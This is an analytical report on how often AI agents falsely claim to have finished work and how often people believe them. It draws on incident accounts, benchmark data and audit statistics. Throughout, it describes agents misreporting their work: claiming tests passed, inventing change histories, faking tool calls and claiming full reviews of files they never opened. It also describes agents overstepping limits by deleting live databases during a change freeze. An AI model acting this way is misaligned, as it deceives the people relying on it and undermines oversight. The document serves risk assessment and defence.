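| Fix a bug, test the fix and deploy it | The test program crashes before running any tests | "All tests pass and the fix is live" | The developer moves on to other work | A nightly job fails, hours later; an outage and the repair |
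| Review 200 contracts for a penalty clause | The agent stops opening files after the first 120 | "I reviewed every file" | The manager signs off, and nobody reads the rest | A supplier invokes the clause, months later; the penalty |
| Take last year's revenue from an attached file | The file-reading tool returns an error | "According to the file, revenue was $4.2 million" | An analyst uses the figure in a valuation | A colleague opens the file, weeks later, or nobody does; a mispriced deal |
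| Move a photo archive to a new disk | The command to create the new folder fails | "All files moved safely" | The user wipes the backup | The user, on next looking for a photo; permanent loss |
| One agent issues refunds, another closes complaints | The refund request times out | "Refund issued", in the case record | The second agent closes the complaint and cancels the reminder | The customer, after the complaint period; $686 and a new dispute |

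Software work has the best public evidence, since programmers file bug reports. Al Hasan and Biswas labelled 86 of their 547 incidents as deception, by which they mean an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something, with no judgement about intent. They labelled 53 as fabrication, which also requires forged evidence such as a fake test log, and 50 as false assurance, a flawed or unverified solution that the agent presents with great authority. One incident can carry several labels, so the sum of these counts is not the number of incidents. The paper also reports 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, more than its main table shows for all tasks, presumably because that tally comes from a separate coding of what the agents did. The collection contains no successful tasks, and Al Hasan and Biswas say that it cannot give the probability of failure per task, so it is better for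 finding scenarios than for estimating how likely they are.

One of those bug reports, from September 2025, resembles the scenario about tests and deployment. A developer told an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, it claimed to have undone the change and said that a comparison of the file versions showed no differences, although the change was still there. The system failed to start. In another report, an agent rewrote a component that the user had told it to preserve, and the new code crashed. The agent then invented a history of earlier code changes to explain the crash. A developer who believes such an explanation loses time looking for the fault in the wrong place, but anyone can quickly check the claim against the project's actual history.

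Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, had similar trouble with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. In a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he wrote that the agent had claimed that unit tests, small automated checks on parts of a program, had passed. He learned otherwise when batch processing failed and he pressed the agent to explain. Discovery depended partly on an automated process, and the delay lasted until that process ran and failed. In a product without such a process, the false report would have gone unnoticed until a customer complained.

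The refund scenario has weaker support. Andon Labs reports that its vending agents sometimes gave customers false information about the status of special orders, and that an agent would usually apologise and correct itself when challenged. One explanation it gives is that the agent failed to use a tool to verify the claim. In one deployment, staff made refunds by hand, and for a while they did not respond as customers asked for their money. An agent in that position could easily say a refund had been made when it had not, though Andon Labs describes no case where one did.

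Smyth and colleagues' tests showed that the contract review scenario can occur without a broken tool. The closest live case that Al Hasan and Biswas mention is an agent that excused a skipped step by saying it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. The revenue figure scenario rests mainly on Guo and colleagues' experiments with unreadable files. Live cases may be scarce because the failure is rare, or because an invented figure looks like any other and only someone who opens the file will catch it. The incident records are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

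Lemkin's experience with Replit also includes a false report that data could not be recovered, the opposite of the report that data has moved safely. During a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, then told him that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded, as Fortune (2025) reported. His posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, which LatestLY reproduces, are both dated 18 July. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback function as covering "any database changes". The same description refers to the development environment, so reading it would have given Lemkin reason to doubt the agent but would not have settled whether the live database was recoverable, which he found out by trying the rollback.

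A false report that data is beyond recovery can cause harm in the same way as a false report of success. The user stops trying to recover the data, and may rebuild the records by hand or let a backup expire. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim instead of relying on it. An assessor should include reports that something is impossible when listing what the agent can say.

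*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes the closest documented case of one agent acting on another's report. A new session treated results as confirmed because an automatic summary listed them as completed. None of the cases collected here includes a financial loss traced to such a chain. The risk still deserves an entry for any product that passes work between agents, because the handoff removes the step where a person might have noticed something odd. The receiving agent also acts quickly, so the complaint in the table could be closed within seconds of the false refund report.

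Most of these accounts come from the person who suffered the loss, and several rely on what the agent said about itself afterwards. An agent's confession is another report by the same agent, so it also needs checking against the records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion of the database, so the deletion is better supported than the claim about the unit tests.

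### How scenarios go wrong

The scenario should name the person or scheduled process that would catch the error, and the record that would reveal it. Writers tend to assume that somebody will notice eventually, but a phrase like "the error comes to light" leaves out the delay, which is needed to estimate the loss. Naming an AI monitor is not enough. The monitors that Andon Labs ran alongside its vending agents had access to only short stretches of conversation and often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth. If nobody would notice, the writer should enter "nobody" and the date of the next audit, if there is one.

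Past incidents can lead an assessor to underestimate how often false reports occur, because someone noticed every one of those incidents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and counted breakdowns that became visible through the developer's objections, so its count would miss a false report that the developer believed. Bug trackers have the same gap. A scenario without precedent may be improbable, or users may never have caught it, so the assessor shouldn't lower its estimated frequency merely because no one has recorded it.

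A trigger can also be too vague to test. "The login fails" seems to be too vague, judging by a developer's experiments with browser agents on a practice website. An agent built on Llama 3.3 70B had to log in, after which the page showed a "Logout" link. In 34 of 89 runs, it logged in correctly, then clicked that link and logged itself out. In one of those runs, it then reported: "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." A separate program that inspected the page caught the error. When the developer placed three other links above "Logout", the failure occurred in none of 26 runs. In another test, with a different model, the developer ended the session halfway through the task, and the agent reported the problem honestly in 18 of 20 runs.

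Although these are small experiments by one person, the two conditions led to very different reports, and both fit the words "the login fails". A tester could reproduce the trigger "after login, the first link on the page is Logout" and measure how often the agent reports falsely. With the vaguer wording, two testers could set up different faults and measure unrelated rates. "The refund tool has a problem" is also too vague, because it covers a timeout, an explicit rejection and a confirmation for a payment that never happens. Each needs a separate entry, or at least a separate test.

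The harm in a scenario may also come from the agent's action rather than its report. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and one request to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent had run into a problem with login credentials and guessed that deleting a storage volume would affect only a test environment. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, cautions that this account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The cloud provider later restored the data.

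Neither account suggests that anybody lost a reservation by believing a false report. To test whether a false report caused a loss, an assessor can ask whether the loss would still have occurred if the agent had reported accurately. At PocketOS it would have, since the database was gone before the agent could report anything. The overwritten files in the Gemini CLI case would also still have been lost. That case is good evidence for the trigger in the photo archive scenario, but the harm in that scenario also requires the user to wipe the backup because of what the agent said.

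An honest report can limit the damage from a destructive action. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user describes how the coding agent Antigravity deleted the contents of a hard drive. The agent admitted what it had done and told the user to stop using the computer and attempt disk recovery. If it had reported a successful clean-up instead, the user might have kept working and overwritten recoverable files. A scenario about false reports would include that additional loss.

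Many real incidents need to be split this way. At Replit, the deletion fails the test because an accurate report would not have saved the database. The false statement about the rollback passes because Lemkin could have lost the data for good by believing it. In the September 2025 bug report, the agent's unauthorised change to the configuration file is one entry. Its claim to have undone the change is another, and the harm from that claim is the extra hours of debugging.

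The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Making an agent check the database before it reports a refund does not stop it from deleting the database. Preventing the deletion requires limits on what the agent may do, such as the Claude Code settings that make the agent ask before taking certain actions. According to Fortune (2026), some programmers prefer to let the agent decide more on its own, partly to save time.

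## Estimating how often it happens

Most published rates of false reporting, like those from Guo and colleagues' experiments with broken tools, are shares of failed tasks. An airline that handles 10,000 requests a month needs the base rate, the share of all requests that end in a false report. It depends on how often the agent fails as well as on how often it misreports a failure:

$$P(\text{false success}) = P(\text{failure})\times P(\text{false success}\mid\text{failure})$$

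If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and reports half of those failures as successes, its base rate of false success reports is 10% of all tasks. If it fails only 2% of its tasks and still reports half of those failures as successes, the base rate is 1%.

### Customer-service runs

Advani analysed 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. The agents failed 1,730 runs, and Advani labelled 616 of those failures as false successes. That is 35.6% of the failures and 6.2% of all runs. The last column of the table shows false successes as a share of all runs for each type of business.

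| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10.4% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6.2% |

The overall rate of 6.2% depends on the mix of domains, and telecom accounts for two-fifths of the runs. 10% is a better starting estimate for an airline. The overall rate is also uncertain because Advani could not classify 361 of the failures from their closing messages. If all of those were false successes, the rate would be 9.9%. If only 92% of the false-success labels are right, as the manual check suggested, it would be 5.7%. Neither figure includes overclaims in runs that succeeded.

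A customer who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs to know a different rate, the share of success messages that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with such a message, that share was about 7%.

GPT-5.2 reported 13% of its failures as successes, the two Anthropic models roughly 30–35%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it often concluded that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. A buyer can't rank the models' base rates from these shares alone, because the base rate also depends on how often a model fails. A model that fails 5% of its tasks and misreports 79% of those failures has a base rate of 4.0%, while one that fails 35% and misreports 13% has a base rate of 4.6%.

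The low telecom rate may be due to a second party checking the result. In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the records. In telecom, the simulated customer can also act and can check the result independently. Advani hypothesizes that such checks nearly eliminate false successes, but the evidence comes from one domain with 15 false successes. Telecom also differs from the other domains in its tasks, which involve troubleshooting devices, and in how often the agents failed them, which was half as often.

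The labels may also contribute to the gap. Advani's search patterns match words such as "refunded", "booked" and "cancelled", which suit an airline better than a phone repair. If a telecom agent falsely wrote "your connection is working again", the message would match none of them and the run would count as ambiguous. But ambiguous runs make up only 18% of telecom failures, so even if every one were a false success, the telecom share would still be less than half the airline's. A better test would run the same tasks twice, once with a customer who can check the result and once with a customer who can't.

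Advani found the same failure in AppWorld, identifying claims of success by the agent's recorded "success" or "fail" status rather than its wording. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are too old to indicate the rate in a current product. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished. The other two produced 3,510 runs, of which 1,425 claimed success but failed the benchmark's tests. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Those 1,425 runs are 75.8% of the failed runs that recorded a status, which is the figure Advani reports, 70.8% of the runs that claimed success, and 40.6% of all 3,510 runs, many of which stopped without recording a status. All 454 runs marked "fail" had in fact failed.

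False successes accounted for 88.2% of these failures on the easiest AppWorld tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. Agents presumably fail easy tasks less often, so the higher share doesn't show that easy tasks are riskier.

### Large file reviews

Tau2-bench gives a rate for short exchanges with a customer. Smyth and colleagues measured misreporting on long tasks the agents could have finished. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, contains five reviews: a security audit of a billing service, a check of cloud settings, a decision on whether to release payment software, a vetting of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog. Each covers between 100 and 519 files. The agent must write a one-page brief and say how it scoped the review.

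Twelve models did each review 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three reviews involving code. That left 1,140 runs. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four open-weight models, whose developers publish the model files, ran in Claude Code. A program checked each run log for files the agent had never opened. If there were any, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's brief, its final message and the list of unopened files, then decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out, or claimed a complete review.

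The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). The report was misleading in 622 of those runs (80.4%), so the base rate of misleading reports on these tasks is 54.6% of all runs. Of the 622 misleading reports, 409 falsely claimed a complete review and 213 did not disclose that the review was incomplete.

| Model | Runs with unopened files | Misleading, share of those runs | Misleading, share of all runs |
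|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65.0% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75.5% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 66.7% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 82.5% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 94.9% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 85.1% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 82.7% | 62% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 75.6% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 90.2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 96.2% | 75% |
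| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 100% | 85.0% | 85% |

GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed a gap in its reviews, but its reports were misleading less often overall than Claude Sonnet 5's because it finished more of its reviews. Gemini's figure is not comparable with the others because it comes only from the two reviews with the most files, the proofs and the backlog.

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and said it had read them all in full. Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

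An agent can open a file and see only one line of it, and among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues also had Opus 4.8 judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its verdicts could still be wrong.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but many of those admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find, so honesty did not cause the higher rate. A manager who reads "I read 74 of the 240 proofs" knows that the rest still need a reader, which a false claim of full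 coverage would hide.

Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to delegate to subagents made misleading reports less common overall but more common among incomplete reviews. They ran six models 1,200 times in total, requiring delegation in half of the runs and prohibiting it in the other half. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, so misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs, even though they rose from 80.7% to 93.8% of incomplete reviews. Sonnet 5 was an exception, with 45 misleading reports in 100 runs without subagents and 48 in 100 with them. The rise among incomplete reviews is hard to interpret, because the reviews that agents fail to finish even with help may be the ones they find hardest to report on accurately.

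The 54.6% figure is best read as an estimate of how often a large review ends in a misleading report, not as a general rate for a risk register. Smyth and colleagues built large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably elicit the behaviour, and they warn against generalising to all agent tasks. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. At the 54.6% rate, if large reviews make up 2% of a product's tasks, they would contribute about 1.1 percentage points to its base rate.

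Something similar happens in ordinary use. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of a user who asked Claude Code to check and fix 80 files. The agent reported that it had done all 80, but it had opened only 11. The user found this out only by looking closer, and nobody knows how many users who received similar reports never checked.

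### Real coding sessions

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had exported the logs of 14,789 sessions to public repositories with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who had agreed to share them. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to search each session for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass with the same model discarded almost half for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

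Agents misreported their work in 22.58% of the episodes in which something had already gone wrong and the developer had said so. Typically, an agent said that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. About 3,640 episodes involved misreporting, or 18 per 100 sessions. Because one session can contain several episodes, at most 18% of sessions included a misreport that the developer challenged.

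Comparing types of tool only by misreporting's share of episodes would mislead a buyer. Misreporting accounted for 26.66% of episodes in command-line tools and 20.36% in code editors, but episodes of any kind were much rarer in command-line tools, at 0.051 per developer message against 0.132 in code editors. Developers therefore challenged misreports roughly half as often per message in command-line tools.

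From February 2025 to April 2026, episodes became rarer per message while the misreporting share grew. Challenged misreports can still become rarer under these conditions. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and the share rose from 20% to 25%, challenged misreports would fall from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages. The growth in the share is statistically significant only when Tang and colleagues pool both types of tool. Within each type, the share rises by an amount that chance could explain. Part of the overall increase may reflect the growing proportion of command-line sessions.

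A larger problem is that the study cannot count the false reports that developers believed. If an agent makes 100 false reports, and developers notice 30 and complain about 20, the study would count only those 20. It would miss the 10 that developers noticed but didn't complain about and the 70 they believed. If a newer agent also makes 100 false reports but words them more convincingly, developers might notice 15 and complain about 10, so the count would halve even though the number of false reports hadn't changed.

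This affects misreporting more than most other failures. A developer who asked for a small change and received a large one can see the problem, but someone has to run the tests to find out that "all tests pass" is false. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of failure are more likely to go unrecorded. Their figures are good evidence that misreporting is a common complaint in real work, but they don't provide a base rate.

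### What developers and METR measured

Developers have access to logs that outsiders can't see. OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to forecast how a new model will behave. It takes past conversations with an older model, has the new model write a new last turn, and labels the results automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that simulated rates of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

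OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on coding tasks taken from its own employees and found that it went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart of such misbehaviour is 0.00251, or about one in 400 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. If the chart includes overclaiming, OpenAI's rate for it is at most about one in 400.

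On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models produced misleading reports in 205 of 300 runs, or 68%. Both results could be right, because OpenAI's tasks include much ordinary work that the model finishes, while Smyth and colleagues chose work that agents often leave unfinished. The counting methods also differ. Smyth and colleagues knew which files each agent had opened, and an automatic labeller without such a list may miss a plausible false claim. A company whose agent mostly does routine coding should expect a rate closer to OpenAI's, if OpenAI's labels caught most of the false reports.

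OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to test its next flagship model, Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover all such behaviour, not only false reports, so false reports may have fallen by more than half, by less, or not at all. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so some of the drop may reflect weaker detection. More direct evidence comes from Apollo Research, which recorded a much lower rate of data falsification for Astra than for Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* mentions this result but doesn't give the figures.

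Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5. Smyth and colleagues cite these scores only as evidence that developers now audit the behaviour. They also cite a risk report for February and March 2026 by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models. METR found that models "overclaim", that they cheat more on its hardest tasks, and that some agents invented accomplishments or presented them misleadingly. This supports the idea that false reports become more common as tasks get harder, but it doesn't provide a rate to use in a risk register.

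METR counted faked tool calls after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a hacking test. It found clear evidence of them in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 run logs, about 7%. The agents expected a scorer to read their logs, so this rate is a poor guide to how often a refund agent would fake tool calls. Auditors still have reason to check records that the agent cannot write to.

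### Auditing a sample of live tasks

A company can estimate its own base rate by drawing a random sample of finished tasks and comparing each final report with the system state. The sample should include tasks that the agent reported as failed, because the base rate is a share of all tasks. A sample drawn from complaints would have the same problem as Tang and colleagues' data.

For each task, the auditor lists the claims in the final report and checks each one against a record that the agent doesn't control. At the airline, a claimed refund should match an entry in the payment ledger. The auditor needs the run log to verify a claim that the agent checked the fare rules. A refund that is missing on Monday may arrive on Wednesday, and a booking that was correct when the agent reported it may have changed since. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how long a refund may take and use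 dated records.

Suppose the airline audits 300 tasks and finds 6 false successes. The estimate is 2%, but another sample of 300 might easily have contained 3 or 10. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Smyth and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when the count is small. If $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of tasks and $z=1.96$, the interval is

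$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.02$ and $n=300$, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. For an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month, this means between 90 and 430 false successes a month, with 200 as the best estimate.

The interval accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. If the auditor could not settle ten of the 300 tasks, the observed share could be anywhere from 2.0% (6 in 300) to 5.3% (16 in 300), and the airline should report both figures. A second auditor who rechecks some of the tasks without seeing the first verdicts can show how many false successes the first one missed. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If all six cases came from one afternoon when the payment system was down, they are better evidence about that afternoon than about a typical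 month, so the sample should cover several weeks.

An audit of this size is too small to show a modest improvement. If the airline changes the agent and finds 2 false successes in the next 300 tasks, down from 6, the drop could be due to chance. With no real change in the rate, eight cases would split at least that unevenly between two equal samples about 29% of the time. To detect a fall from 2% to 1% reliably, each audit would need about 2,300 tasks.

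The true rate of false successes can be above zero even if an audit of 300 tasks finds none. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the airline can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks audited approximates this limit. At 10,000 tasks a month, the airline could therefore still have almost 100 false successes a month. To lower the limit to 0.1%, it would have to audit about 3,000 tasks and find no false successes.

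A random sample is especially likely to miss rare faults. In the earlier example of the payment queue, 18 of every 10,000 refunds ended in a false report. An audit of 300 refunds would miss all of them 58% of the time. Estimating each step of that scenario separately works better. The airline can compare the queue's confirmations with the payment ledger for a whole month to see how often the queue drops a refund. Testers can then reproduce the fault 20 times in a copy of the system and check what the agent reports each time.

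If the queue drops 20 of 10,000 refunds a month and the agent reports success in 18 of the 20 tests, the Wilson interval for its misreporting rate is 70% to 97%, or 14 to 19 false reports a month. That range is far narrower than the random audit could provide, but it covers only this one fault. The airline still needs the random audit to catch false reports from causes nobody has thought to test.

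## Estimating how often users believe the report

A false report does no damage if the customer finds out in time. To estimate its losses, an airline whose audits point to 200 false reports a month therefore also needs to know what share of customers rely on the report without anyone catching the error while it can still be fixed. Reliance here refers to what customers do rather than how much they trust the agent, since a customer can distrust an agent and still never check her refund.

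### Access, checking and detection

To catch a false report, a user needs a record to compare it with, has to look at that record, and has to learn from it that the work failed while there is still time to act. Let $a$ be the share of misled users who have access to such a record, $c$ the share of those who check it, and $d$ the share of checks that reveal the failure in time. With $T$ for the trigger, $M$ for the misleading report and $R$ for reliance, as before,

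$$P(R\mid T,M)=1-a\,c\,d$$

The formula correctly counts a user who checks and finds nothing wrong as relying on the report, because she also stops asking. If someone else, such as a clerk who reconciles payments, independently catches a share $s$ of the remaining errors in time, the result should be multiplied by $1-s$.

In the refund scenario, almost every customer can open their card statement, so $a$ is close to 1. Suppose half of them look for the refund before the deadline for disputing the charge. Refunds take days to arrive, so a missing one doesn't prove that the agent was wrong. If only a third of those who look conclude that something has failed, customers catch one false report in six, which gives a reliance figure like the earlier "five out of six". Now suppose the message gave a date by which the money should arrive, and 90% of those who looked then acted on a missing payment.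 Reliance would fall to 55%, or about 10 of the 18 misled customers instead of 15, even though nobody would be checking more often.

In the file review, the manager has the folder of 200 contracts, but it doesn't show which ones the agent opened. Suppose four of the 80 unread contracts contain the penalty clause. If she reads ten contracts at random and compares them with the agent's summary, she has a 19% chance of picking at least one of those four. If half of all managers do this, 9% catch the false report and 91% rely on it. If she instead checked ten random contracts against a list of opened files from the run log, she would find an unread one more than 99% of the time.

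*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, makes the general point that a human check is limited by what the reviewer can observe. It cites an experiment in which reviewers gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because the bugs were in code and internal states that the reviewers didn't see.

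### Automation bias and complacency

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms before language models existed. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means relying on the system's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

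Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts and beginners and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent them. An assessor should therefore be sceptical of a plan that consists of telling users to double-check.

Complacency lowers $c$, the share of users who check. Automation bias can lower $d$ as well, since a user who already believes the report may read an ambiguous record as confirmation. A completion report may be harder to guard against than a faulty cockpit display, because it implies that nothing is left to monitor.

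### Experiments with agents

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks in a simulation, including currency exchange, a credit card payment and a flight booking. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

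The currency task comes closest to a false report of completion. It required two transactions, but a fault in the plan made the agent skip one, and no run ended correctly in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan. Even so, 52% of the 63 participants who left everything to the agent (95% interval 40% to 64%) said they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome, as did 56% of those who reviewed the actions one by one. Across the six tasks, involving users in the work did not significantly improve how well their trust matched the actual result.

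The study's figures on trust in plans look worse but are harder to interpret, because a flawed plan could still work. When participants saw a flawed plan that they couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted it, depending on the task and group. But on the credit card task, 78% of the fully automatic runs ended correctly, so trusting that plan was often reasonable.

The participants were not moving their own money, and He and colleagues paid them a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. A customer who is owed $686 has more reason to check. But she gets only one message, while the participants could follow the individual steps.

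In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. They were often highly confident even when they missed the silent defects. Many did check the output, but they ran generic checks that could not expose the defect, or misread evidence that exposed it. A product team that measured only how often these people checked would have overestimated how well they caught defects.

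Better inspection tools don't necessarily stop users from believing false reports. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for inspecting the steps of agents that operate a computer. The 12 participants found errors faster with it (by 0.65 standard deviations), but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85 standard deviations). Twelve people are too few to estimate either effect precisely, but the second is a reason to measure missed errors as well as speed.

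### What makes a report convincing

A false report of a refund can include an exact amount, a fluent closing and a reminder of earlier successful work, none of which is evidence that the refund was issued. Researchers have tested some features like these, but mostly in answers to questions.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained information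 about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

In a second experiment, with 179 of these participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. For GPT-3.5, the typical long version had 115 words and the short one 34. The shortest had about 9 words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but did not help them spot wrong answers. The measure of discrimination was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hedged wording strongly lowered confidence with all three models.

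| Feature | Evidence that it raises belief |
|---|---|
| A longer explanation | Tested by Steyvers and colleagues: confidence rose, discrimination did not |
| Wording that sounds sure | Tested by Steyvers and colleagues: a strong effect |
| A neat, plausible structure | Proposed by He and colleagues to explain their results, but not varied |
| Specific amounts or reference numbers | Not varied in either study |
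| A fluent closing such as "all set" | Not varied separately from other wording in either study |
| A record of earlier successes | Not varied in either study; complacency research suggests an effect |

People may not need a record of successes before they believe an assistant. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied on the model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial. By the final trials without feedback, participants with low initial confidence changed their minds in response to the model 89% of the time, compared with 44% for those with high confidence. A consistently unhelpful model was more persuasive than chance unless people were both very confident beforehand and received feedback on its failures.

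An airline customer has neither protection. She doesn't independently know whether the payment system accepted her refund, and she gets feedback weeks later, if at all.

An assessor can test, without deceiving real customers, whether an exact amount makes a refund message more convincing. Recruited participants could read true and false messages, with and without the "$686", and choose whether to check a mock card statement. If including the amount reduces the share who check equally for true and false messages, it makes people more likely to believe a message but no better at telling whether it is true.

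### Developers who push back

Logs of real coding work seem to contradict these experiments, because developers object so often that they evidently don't accept whatever an agent tells them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers objected in the SWE-chat logs, an early part of which Tang and colleagues also used. In the April 2026 release, developers pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. In the September release, which has almost 18,000 sessions, the figure for Claude Code sessions is about 46%, or 50% counting the times a developer interrupted the agent.

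But pushback covers much more than disbelief. It includes a developer changing her mind and telling the agent to skip the tests. The labels are also rough. A small language model assigned them, and it agreed with human annotators on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Baumann and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Transluce that found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Although sessions and turns are different units, most of the pushback must concern something other than false reports of success.

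Whether the developers could see the result probably matters more than how experienced they were. In one exchange, an agent reported a successful fix, and the developer replied with a screenshot of the feature still failing. User interface work, where the result appears on the screen, tied with one other kind of work for the highest pushback rate, 74%. Developers also change their minds about how an interface should look, so visibility can't explain all of that pushback.

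Faults that don't show on a screen are a better test of oversight. Developers objected about equally often whether or not they left the coding to the agent. But when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The developers had accepted that code, so their frequent objections clearly did not keep these weaknesses out. Many of them may never have looked for such weaknesses, though, and some of the scanner's findings may be harmless.

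He and colleagues also found that participants with more experience of automatic assistants matched their trust to the actual outcome slightly less well, with a correlation of −0.20. This is a reason not to assume that experienced users are more cautious.

The SWE-chat logs leave out sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, which would include some of the strongest disbelief. They also come from early adopters working on public code. For a coding product with similar users, they support a high value for $a$ and a fairly high one for $c$. Those values shouldn't be used for a refund agent, whose customers can't check a report by running code or opening the payment ledger. Even developers have to catch many of the problems themselves, since most of the visible fixes Tang and colleagues found came after a developer objected.

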